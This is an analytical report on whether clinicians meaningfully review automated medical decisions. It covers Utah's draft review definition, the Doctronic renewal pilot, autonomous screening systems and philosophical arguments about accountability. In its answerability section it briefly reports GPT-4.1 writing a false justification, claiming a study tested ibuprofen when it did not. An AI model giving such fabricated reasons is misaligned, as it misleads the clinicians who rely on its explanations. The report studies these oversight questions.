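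The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a package separate from the AI Act changes. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the new wording would instead set out when organisations may make them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Organisations that depend on the current text should check whether the EU has adopted the change.

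### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

The rules above mostly leave "review" undefined, but a draft law in Utah tries to define it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a state legislator, Dave Shallenberger, published the draft on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session. The office says on its *Policy Work* page that it wants responsibility to fall "where the real decision was made" and not on whoever is easiest to name. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office is asking for comments.

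The blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft definition of meaningful review. A licensed provider must assess "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives anything, and must be free to change or reject it. The draft also lists five things that don't count as meaningful review.

At a hypothetical clinic, software drafts renewals of blood pressure medicine. Every evening, a physician gets a list of 200 drafts, each showing the patient's name, the drug and the dose. She has 20 minutes to review them, or six seconds per draft. She can untick any draft before pressing "approve all", and nothing goes to a pharmacy until she presses it.

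| What does not count as meaningful review | The clinic |
|---|---|
| Checking only a sample of the outputs | Fails if she opens ten records and approves the other 190 because those ten looked fine |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | Passes, because the prescriptions wait for her approval |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | Fails if she checks only that every line has a drug and a dose |
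| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | Passes, but would fail if the software sent the remaining drafts at midnight |
| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | Fails, because six seconds and a drug name can't show whether the dose is still safe |

The clinic fails even though a licensed physician must approve every prescription before it is sent and can reject any of them. The main problem is that she didn't consider each patient before clicking "approve all". If she had, sending the prescriptions with one click would do no harm. The clinic would have to show her each patient's recent blood pressure readings, kidney tests and other medicines, and give her time to read them. At one minute per patient, 200 renewals would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The draft, as described, sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have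 to judge whether one minute is enough.

Failing the definition could also change how the state classifies the software. Nonalgorithmic says that an "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a provider's "affirmative decision", while an "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The clinic's software seems to fit both descriptions, because the physician's click looks like an affirmative decision but isn't a meaningful review. If classified as autonomous, the software could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Utah's existing prescription pilot has such an agreement, and its physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then only about 10% of later ones. The legislature could remove the overlap by defining an affirmative decision as one that follows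 a meaningful review.

PxDx, as ProPublica described it, would fail the last test in the table by a wide margin. But the draft doesn't appear to cover an insurer's claims department, because the state would enforce it through health facilities' licences.

California's AB 1979 would treat the clinic differently because it sets no minimum review. It requires reasonable steps to keep the physician able to exercise independent judgement. Six seconds per patient would be hard to defend as reasonable. But if the clinic gave her three and a half hours and the full records, it could meet that duty even if she approved all 200 unread. Under the Utah draft, those approvals would not count as meaningful reviews. It more directly addresses whether each patient's case was reviewed, but it's also harder to enforce, because a regulator would need evidence of what the physician considered, such as logs of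 which records she opened and for how long.

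## Systems that act without a clinician's decision on each case

If a clinic's physician approves prescriptions without reading them, the clinic could remove the approval step and let the software act alone. Laboratories have done something similar with routine blood results for decades, and some clinics now screen people with diabetes for eye damage without a doctor looking at the images. These systems are exceptions to the rule that a qualified person makes the final decision. Their safety depends on what they decide alone, what they pass to a person, how well their errors have been measured, and who is responsible for them.

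### Routine blood results

A hospital laboratory measures a patient's blood potassium at 4.2 millimoles per litre, which is normal. Software checks the result against rules and releases it to the patient's record before a technologist has seen it. Laboratories call this autoverification. The rules typically check that the analyser reported no fault, that recent quality-control samples gave the right values, and that the result falls within set limits. They also check for burst red cells, which leak potassium and falsely raise the reading, and for an implausible change since the patient's last test.

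Many laboratories release well over half of their routine chemistry results automatically, which leaves technologists more time for results that may be wrong or dangerous. If a potassium result is 6.9 mmol/L, for example, the software holds it for a technologist, who may rerun the sample or phone the ward, because a true value that high can stop the heart.

The College of American Pathologists expects the laboratory director to approve the rules, and staff to test them before use and after changes. The laboratory must also be able to trace which results the software released and to suspend the software quickly. By approving the rules, the director in effect decides in advance what happens to every result of a certain kind, and is accountable for that decision. The software determines only whether a measurement is fit to release, and the doctor who ordered the test still decides what it means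 for the patient.

The rules cannot detect some errors, such as a nurse putting the wrong patient's name on a tube when both patients have normal potassium.

### Cervical smears that nobody reads

AutoPap went further by letting a laboratory report a cancer screening test as normal without a person looking at the slide. In a conventional smear test, a technologist searches a slide under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones. AutoPap, a machine built by the company NeoPath, scanned the slides and scored how likely each was to be abnormal.

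The FDA first approved AutoPap in 1995 as a second check on slides that people had already called normal. In 1998 it approved the machine for primary screening, which let laboratories file the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, without human review. Technologists screened the rest, and the machine selected at least 15% of slides for a second check. The arrangement excluded slides from women at high risk of cervical cancer.

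The main evidence came from a study of about 25,000 slides at five laboratories, in which screening with AutoPap found more abnormal slides than the laboratories' usual practice. But in MAVARIC, a later British randomised trial of a successor to AutoPap and a rival system, computer-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for precancerous changes that need treatment. In most of the assisted readings, people examined only the parts of the slide that the machine had picked out, which may explain the lower sensitivity. The trial's overall result doesn't show how safe the unread slides were.

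If the machine wrongly filed a woman's slide, no reviewer could catch the error. Her safeguards were the cap on unread slides, the exclusion of high-risk patients, and her next routine smear. The laboratory remained responsible for the report.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and people often notice nothing until they lose some of their sight. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for detecting this damage. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

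A staff member in a primary care clinic photographs both of the patient's eyes. If the images are good enough, the software produces a result without a doctor having to read them. If it reports more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the result includes an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, it includes advice to test again in 12 months.

In the pivotal trial, published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where the staff who took the photographs had no previous experience of retinal imaging. An independent reading centre judged the same patients from more extensive images. Among the 819 people with complete data, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%, although the 95% confidence interval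 for sensitivity (81.8% to 91.2%) includes values below its target.

If 10% of the people screened have the disease, these figures imply that about half of the referrals will be correct, and that about 1.5% of people with a negative result will have the disease. A wrong referral leads to an unnecessary appointment with a specialist. A missed case usually goes undetected until the next test, a year later. Most patients can tolerate that delay because the disease tends to progress slowly, but some won't return for the test.

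The system is authorised only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. It doesn't screen for glaucoma or eye tumours, so a negative result can't replace a full eye examination or justify a clinic telling patients that their eyes are healthy.

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the software's performance when clinics use it as the label instructs, and it carries malpractice insurance. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, has argued that a primary care doctor who can't check the diagnosis shouldn't be held responsible for it. The clinic still has to choose eligible patients and make sure those who test positive see a specialist.

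### Breast screening with one reader or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. Two large studies used AI to change this process in different ways, but radiologists still read every scan in both studies.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The score alone therefore determined that most women would not get a second reader, but a radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman for more tests.

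Germany's observational PRAIM study covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every scan and could choose to use a viewer in which the software marked some scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a safety alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

The figures below come from the MASAI trial's main results (Hernström et al., 2025) and interval-cancer results (Gommers et al., 2026), and from the PRAIM paper (Eisemann et al., 2025). Interval cancers are cancers that women discover between screening rounds, including those that the earlier reading missed.

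| | MASAI: AI against double reading | PRAIM: AI against double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 against 5.0 | 6.7 against 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% against 1.9% | 3.7% against 3.8% |
| Workload | 44% fewer readings | Same number of readings, less time on scans marked normal |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 against 1.76 | Not reported |
| Radiologists per scan | One or two | Two |

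Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them doesn't by itself prove a benefit. Interval cancers are a better test of whether removing the second reader caused screening to miss dangerous tumours. In MASAI, the ratio of the interval-cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. That rules out an increase of more than 18%, which met the trial's standard for being no worse, but it doesn't prove a reduction.

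PRAIM gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the scans that the software marked as normal, about 57% of those in the AI group. Radiologists sent some of these scans for further discussion anyway and found 20 cancers among them. Screening would therefore have missed at least 20 cancers if these roughly 148,000 scans had gone unread. The true number could be higher, because a radiologist who sees the "normal" label may look less carefully. Over the same period, the safety alert helped radiologists find 204 cancers that one of them had first passed over.

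The comparison between the PRAIM groups is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and may have preferred it for easier scans. The researchers could only partly correct for this with statistics.

### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Some European hospitals can already buy software that reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist, which neither breast study tried with breast images. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022. It writes a final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality, and passes every other image to a radiologist. The FDA does not appear to have authorised an equivalent product, and chest X-ray software in the United States is generally used alongside a radiologist's reading.

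Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images for a radiologist to review, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The original radiology reports had identified about 72% of the abnormal images, as judged later by specialists in chest imaging.

But the software would have reported only 130 of the 1,529 images by itself. Ten of those were abnormal, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. Nearly three quarters of the patients in the study had an abnormal X-ray, and the proportion of wrong reports should be much lower among healthier people. A hospital would need to measure that proportion in its own patients before switching the software on.

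The study used stored images, so it can't show whether anyone would have been harmed. Certification also doesn't settle who is accountable to a patient whose tumour the software reported as normal. The hospital and the manufacturer would have to agree on that beforehand.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions under a temporary agreement that relaxes state rules. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About 190 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Doctronic left out all injectables.

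A patient confirms their identity on Doctronic's website and answers questions about their medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot is designed to send straightforward renewals to a local pharmacy and transfer other patients to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

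Utah planned to reduce human review in three phases, but published accounts of the terms differ:

| | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one: a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients in total (Healthesystems and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)) | First 250 prescriptions in each class of drug (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*) |
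| Phase two: physicians review renewals afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients (Healthesystems) | A 10% sample (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) |

The difference matters for safety because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one per drug, so the review could easily miss a problem with a particular medicine. A review of 250 prescriptions in each class would be far more likely to find it. Even then, finding no serious errors in 250 reviews would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1.2%.

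Seven months after its launch, the best-known American pilot of autonomous prescribing was still in phase one, which required a physician to authorise every renewal.

The results from its first five months come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Per 1,000 requests, this gives:

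| AI's output | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | About 655 |
| | Only the second physician agreed | About 43 |
| | Neither agreed | About 22 |
| Refer to a physician (280) | Referral was right | About 193 |
| | Referral was too cautious | About 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise that figure but not lower it. Doctronic can therefore report that a physician supported 97% of the recommended renewals. A fairer test would also have given the second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved. Before the launch, Doctronic had told Utah's regulators that its system matched physicians in 99.2% of cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

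Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can respond to the overly cautious referrals by tuning the system to approve more renewals. That would save patients time, but it could let through some renewals that a physician would have stopped. Doctronic would need to measure the errors again after the change.

After about three months, Utah's AI office said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor to moderate at most. Because physicians authorised every renewal, these results can't show how safe the AI would be alone. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, although the office judged that the system's guardrails substantially limited the risk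 to ordinary users.

A doctor who renews a blood pressure drug may want to see the patient's latest kidney tests, which the Doctronic chatbot may not have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, comparing the advantages of access with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is reasonable for stable patients, but a clinician with an incomplete record can phone the patient's usual doctor, while the chatbot has to detect that something is missing.

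In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned of the programme only after the launch. The AI office replied that it vets each company's safety plan thoroughly. It has since formed a working group with the board and begun an independent review of the data.

Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The insurance should provide money for an injured patient, but the patient still has to establish who was at fault.

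### Licensing a company to treat patients

Utah's agreement covers one company and one task. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to create a permanent licence for companies that deliver care through AI. It published version 2.1 of its model law on 25 September 2026. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa that year, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

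The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026, August text of version 2.0) would let an AI service licensed at the highest level of autonomy diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. The service could order any prescription drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. Nonalgorithmic describes the same main terms in version 2.1.

A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one if it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If the state missed the deadline, the company would receive a provisional licence for up to another 90 days, based on its sworn statement that it met the safety and insurance requirements. Patients could therefore receive autonomous care before officials had finished judging the evidence.

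The state could limit a new provider to certain counties or a maximum number of patients. However, some people, including those with a severe or terminal illness, could bypass those limits with a physician's referral or attestation, so the patients a mistake could harm most would be among the first to gain wider access.

Restrictions on what AI providers may do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block a new one. The governor would appoint the board, which would have four licensed health professionals, four experts in fields such as technology, ethics or patient safety, and one member representing the public. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy.

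The company would have to carry malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000 and name a physician as medical director. Holding that title would not by itself make the physician liable for what the AI does. During the provisional period, the law would cap damages for pain and suffering, except in cases such as gross negligence. The company would also have to keep a copy of each version of its decision logic for two years so that auditors could rerun a case. This requirement would not cover parts the company can't access, such as another company's language model, even though the mistake may have come from one of those parts.

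Cicero's best argument concerns patients who can't get a doctor. Provider shortages and long waits already cause harm, and people who turn to unregulated consumer apps have little recourse when the advice is wrong. A licensed provider with insurance and mandatory reporting could be safer. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by the American union AFT, nurses and physicians object that the law would weaken protections for patients and let autonomous systems take over clinicians' responsibilities.

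The American Medical Association rejects licensing AI as a physician. Its November 2026 statement, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. On 9 November, its delegates also adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

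The AMA doesn't oppose every form of AI autonomy. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises the voluntary framework the AMA published in October. Under the framework, an organisation should define the AI's task, the evidence that the AI can perform it, what the AI may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The AI's authority can then grow or shrink with its measured performance. This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's June policy, which described AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

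The framework also uses the word "licensure", but defines it as permission for a system to work in a specific clinical role. IDx-DR would easily fit that definition. Under the Cicero model, a company would become a type of health care provider, and its scope could extend across much of medicine if its software passed the benchmarks. AI companies and physicians both have an economic interest in the outcome, since the companies would gain a market and physicians could lose work.

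Other proposals borrow from the way hospitals supervise doctors. A table in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a system in which a licensed AI would repeat its benchmark tests every year. Each hospital would decide which of the licensed tasks the AI could perform there. If the AI's results in the hospital's own patients fell below a threshold, the hospital could switch it off without waiting for the state.

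### What the established exceptions have in common

The longest-running exceptions each have a narrow task, known error rates, someone accountable for the system, and a way to refer difficult cases to a person. The newer proposals lack some of these conditions.

| System | Task | Measured error | Route to a person | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results | Release results that meet set rules | The laboratory's own tests | Staff review every held result | Laboratory director |
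| AutoPap | File the lowest-scoring slides | Comparison with routine practice | None for a filed slide until the next smear | Laboratory |
| Diabetic eye screening | Detect one disease | Prospective trial | Referral after a positive result or poor images | Maker for the software, clinic for its use |
| MASAI | Choose one reader or two | Randomised trial with interval cancers | A radiologist reads every scan | Radiologists and the screening programme |
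| Normal chest X-rays | Report images without abnormalities | Mostly studies of stored images | A radiologist reads all other images | Unsettled unless the hospital and maker agree |
| Utah's renewals | Renew about 190 drugs | Agreement with the company's physicians | Doctronic's physicians and the pharmacist | Insured, but the patient must establish who was at fault |
| Fully autonomous provider under the model law | Whatever its licence covers | Benchmarks, which a late decision can postpone | Escalation rules, or the patient finds another provider | The company, with capped damages at first |

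AutoPap did not send the slides it filed to a person for review, and the limits on its use only partly made up for that. Autonomous eye screening has the same weakness when the result is negative. A patient with blurred vision needs an eye examination even if the software found no retinopathy, so the clinic has to ask about symptoms as well as take the photographs.

Utah's pilot lacks an independent measure of error. Before the state moves it to phase two, physicians outside the company could decide a random sample of renewals without seeing the AI's recommendation, and researchers could follow those patients for side effects and missed monitoring. The model law's "diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe" is too broad a task for a single error rate. A state that adopted the law could require separate evidence for each condition and drug class, but that rule might itself need six votes from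 the advisory board.

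## Why a qualified person should answer for the decision

A person can be accountable for a decision without making it case by case. For example, a laboratory director who approves the rules for releasing normal blood results is accountable for thousands of results that she never sees. Organisations that promise a human final decision usually want the same person to decide each case and be accountable for it. Four arguments support this promise, but some of them justify only making a person accountable, not having that person decide each case.

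### Knowledge

The argument from knowledge has three premises. A good decision depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes. The software received only some of this information. The clinician has the rest, or can get it by asking, and will use it to correct the output.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or for a patient in a hospital without blood supplies. A doctor who knows about the refusal or the shortage can question the estimate or choose another treatment.

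The second premise could become false for many facts. A hospital can, for example, add a field to the record for patients who refuse transfusions. Wishes are harder to record in advance. A man with advanced cancer may not know whether he wants another round of chemotherapy until someone explains what it would involve.

The third premise is the weakest. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. When they saw a risk score, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A doctor who sees a precise estimate of surgical risk might likewise give less thought to what the patient said about living independently.

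The argument also depends on who the reviewer is. An insurer's medical director who never opens the patient's file has no more information about the case than the software does. The patient's wishes are irrelevant to variant classification, although symptoms and family history matter.

### Answerability

Anyone seriously affected by a decision can reasonably ask why it was made. A proper answer gives the reasons that actually led to the decision, and it comes from someone who can change the decision if those reasons are bad. A person must answer for the decision if software can't both give those reasons and change the decision.

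Crootof and colleagues note that even the designers of some deep learning models can't explain how the models reach a conclusion. A clinician who approves an output without understanding it can't explain it either, and can only invent a justification afterwards. A language model will write reasons on request, but they may be false, as when GPT-4.1 wrote that a study had tested ibuprofen when it had not.

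The stronger part of this argument is that a qualified person can revise the decision. A radiologist who learns that a patient had brain surgery last month can reread the scan, amend the report and phone the surgeon. Software could reprocess the scan with the new information, but somebody has to notice that the information matters and have the authority to withdraw the old report.

People may also accept a decision more readily if a human made it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. Greater acceptance is a poor reason to add a reviewer, because a signature from someone who never looked at the case could reassure people just as much.

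### Sanction

A medical board can take away a doctor's licence. The prospect of losing it gives the doctor a reason to take care, and removing a dangerous doctor protects future patients. Software has no livelihood to lose, which is the argument for requiring a licensed person to make the decision.

However, regulators can also take a product off the market, which may protect more patients than suspending one doctor because many hospitals use the same software. Companies can lose money and customers too. But a doctor's licence gives an individual a personal stake in this patient's case.

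That stake encourages care only if the person could have acted differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that holding people legally responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court if they lack the relevant knowledge, capacity or opportunity. The threat of punishment could even make reviewers less independent if they think agreeing with the software will be easier to defend.

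### The patient's claim to a decider who can be challenged

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone reduces that person to data, even if the decision is good. Some Europeans describe a human in the loop as a fundamental right. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". In the weaker version, the human matters because of what they do, such as considering individual circumstances or letting the patient contest the result.

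According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argues that anyone who dispenses justice in a democracy must also be subject to the laws they apply. The equivalent in health care would be a medical director who refuses a patient rehabilitation and might one day need it herself.

This argument applies better to refusals of care than to diagnosis, because whether a scan shows a bleed does not depend on whether whoever or whatever reads it could have one. The strong version of the argument is also hard to reconcile with the wishes of a patient who prefers the more accurate reader, human or not.

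The weaker version still holds despite these objections, but it requires more than a signature. If a doctor spends six seconds on an approval, the patient has a named decision-maker but no real chance to persuade her. A right to request human review afterwards helps only some people. Green points out that it puts the burden on those the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it.

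### If the system is more accurate than the clinician

Greater accuracy weakens the four arguments to different degrees:

| Argument | Does it still hold? | What it then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes for wishes and facts the system lacks, but not when both have the same evidence | Someone who talks to the patient before treatment |
| Answerability | Yes, though the reasons increasingly concern the system's performance | Someone who can explain the reliance on the system and reopen the case |
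| Sanction | Yes for carelessness, but not for reasonable reliance on the better system | Duties the person can realistically carry out |
| Patient's claim | Yes, especially for refusals and disputed choices | Someone with the time and authority to hear a challenge |

An AI system's accuracy most undermines the assumption that a person can check each output. Green describes this as an old problem with automation, in which an organisation adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Staff can find it harder to judge whether a prediction is right than to make one themselves.

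A doctor might honestly tell a patient, "I followed the AI system because it is right more often than I am on scans like yours." The patient can challenge that reason by asking whether the system was tested on people of her age or ancestry. The best person to answer may be the department head who chose the software, even if someone else signed the report.

If the system is accurate enough, then, the four arguments require that patients can reach a person who can change the outcome, and that someone talks with them whenever the right choice depends on what they want. None of the arguments requires a qualified person to decide every case.

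### The responsibility gap

On the traditional view, a machine's maker or operator is responsible for the consequences of using it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that neither can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because neither can in principle predict it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

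The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the claim that the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

But people can be responsible for a risk without predicting each outcome. A hospital can measure how many scans its bleed detector gets wrong, even though it can't know in advance which ones. If it knew that figure and still had nobody read the unflagged scans, it would be responsible for the missed bleeds.

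The gap is more serious when nobody has measured the errors of the AI version in use, because the person who signs can't know what risk they are taking.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can remain responsible for the results of highly autonomous systems if they keep "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because the person may lack information or options, or may control only the less important parts of the process. They propose two necessary conditions.

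The first, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is whether the result would have changed if those facts or reasons had been different. Their example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted the pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A chest X-ray model could make the same kind of mistake if it learned to recognise the portable machines that hospitals use for their sickest patients.

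The second, **tracing**, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. That person doesn't have to be present for every action. For example, a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency, and the designers should make that check possible.

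Both conditions can be applied to people who approve flagged items:

| | Database editor approving a flagged entry | Laboratory director signing a report on a flagged variant |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Met if she reads the paper and would reject the entry on finding that the study tested another drug; not met if she reads only the software's explanation | Met if someone checks the evidence, so that a badly run experiment would lower the variant's score; not met if she accepts the total unchecked |
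| Tracing | Met if she knows that the software can't read images or supplementary tables, and that others will hold her responsible for accepting the entry | Met if she knows which variants the filters remove, and that she is responsible for the report |

Two competent people can share the work and still leave no one properly responsible for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a laboratory, a bioinformatician might know that a filter removes certain splicing variants and assume that the director allows for this. The director knows that she answers for the report but believes the variant list is complete, so neither of them meets the tracing condition. The laboratory could fix this by training the director and listing the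 filter's exclusions on the sign-out screen.

The account doesn't specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them, so two editors could disagree about whether reading five passages from a paper is enough. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. An insurer that deliberately configured its software to refuse valid claims could meet both conditions, and it would be responsible for the refusals because it was in control.

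Meaningful human control has since entered the wider debate about AI. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents it as a response to legal and ethical responsibility gaps. The paper also describes a "human-in-command" arrangement, in which people determine how a system works at a high level. The laboratory director who approves the rules for blood results fits that description.

### Blame without control

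A named decision-maker can also become a convenient person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

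Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The public blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. She studied perceptions of blame in a few prominent accidents, so her work can't show how often clinicians are blamed unfairly.

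The hypothetical hospital where one pharmacist has 54 seconds per flag illustrates the risk. If she approves a fatal dose, her name is on the record, but the name of the manager who set her workload is not. Crootof and colleagues say that a person in the loop might legitimately be held responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision, and the pharmacist lacks at least the time.

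A fairer arrangement would divide responsibility by who could have prevented the mistake. The maker would answer for defects and weaknesses it failed to disclose. The hospital would answer for the threshold, staffing and training, and the pharmacist for what she could reasonably have checked in the time she had. Who compensates the family is a separate legal question.

When responsibility is shared, each party can blame the others. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands and used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine as an example. The hospital and the AI's maker can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before launch, who is responsible for each kind of failure, and by naming someone who must respond to the patient while they work out the cause.

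### Oversight that people can't perform

Green makes a broader objection after examining 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that people keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches are flawed because most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight, and because promising it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use.

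Green's example from criminal justice is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing but upheld Loomis's sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that can't change any. A hospital makes a similar mistake when it advertises software as better than its doctors and then, after an error, calls it only a second opinion.

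Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The reviewers may have prevented many false accusations, although the two groups of cases may also have differed. But the error rate after review was still high enough to support Green's view that an agency should repair or abandon such a system instead of relying on reviewers to make it safe.

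Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they begin. He does not propose simply removing people. How much the algorithm should do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A well-tested system could release normal potassium results mostly alone, because this needs little discretion. People should make cancer treatment decisions, which need much more, and use software to help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

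His evidence comes largely from courts, policing and general experiments, and medicine may differ. But in the clinical trials described earlier, doctors who did better with AI still missed many of its mistakes, so those trials don't refute his objection.

### Specifying what the person is for

Crootof and colleagues object to adding a person without deciding what that person should do. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers make this mistake when they add a human to fix an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the strengths of the two will simply combine.

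They list nine possible roles, and a person suited to one may be useless in another:

| Role | What the person does in a hospital or laboratory |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors and bias, or adapts the output to the patient |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treats the patient as a person and hears objections |
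| Accountability | Answers for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Shows that the organisation has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slows the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job |
| Interface | Enters symptoms or explains the result |

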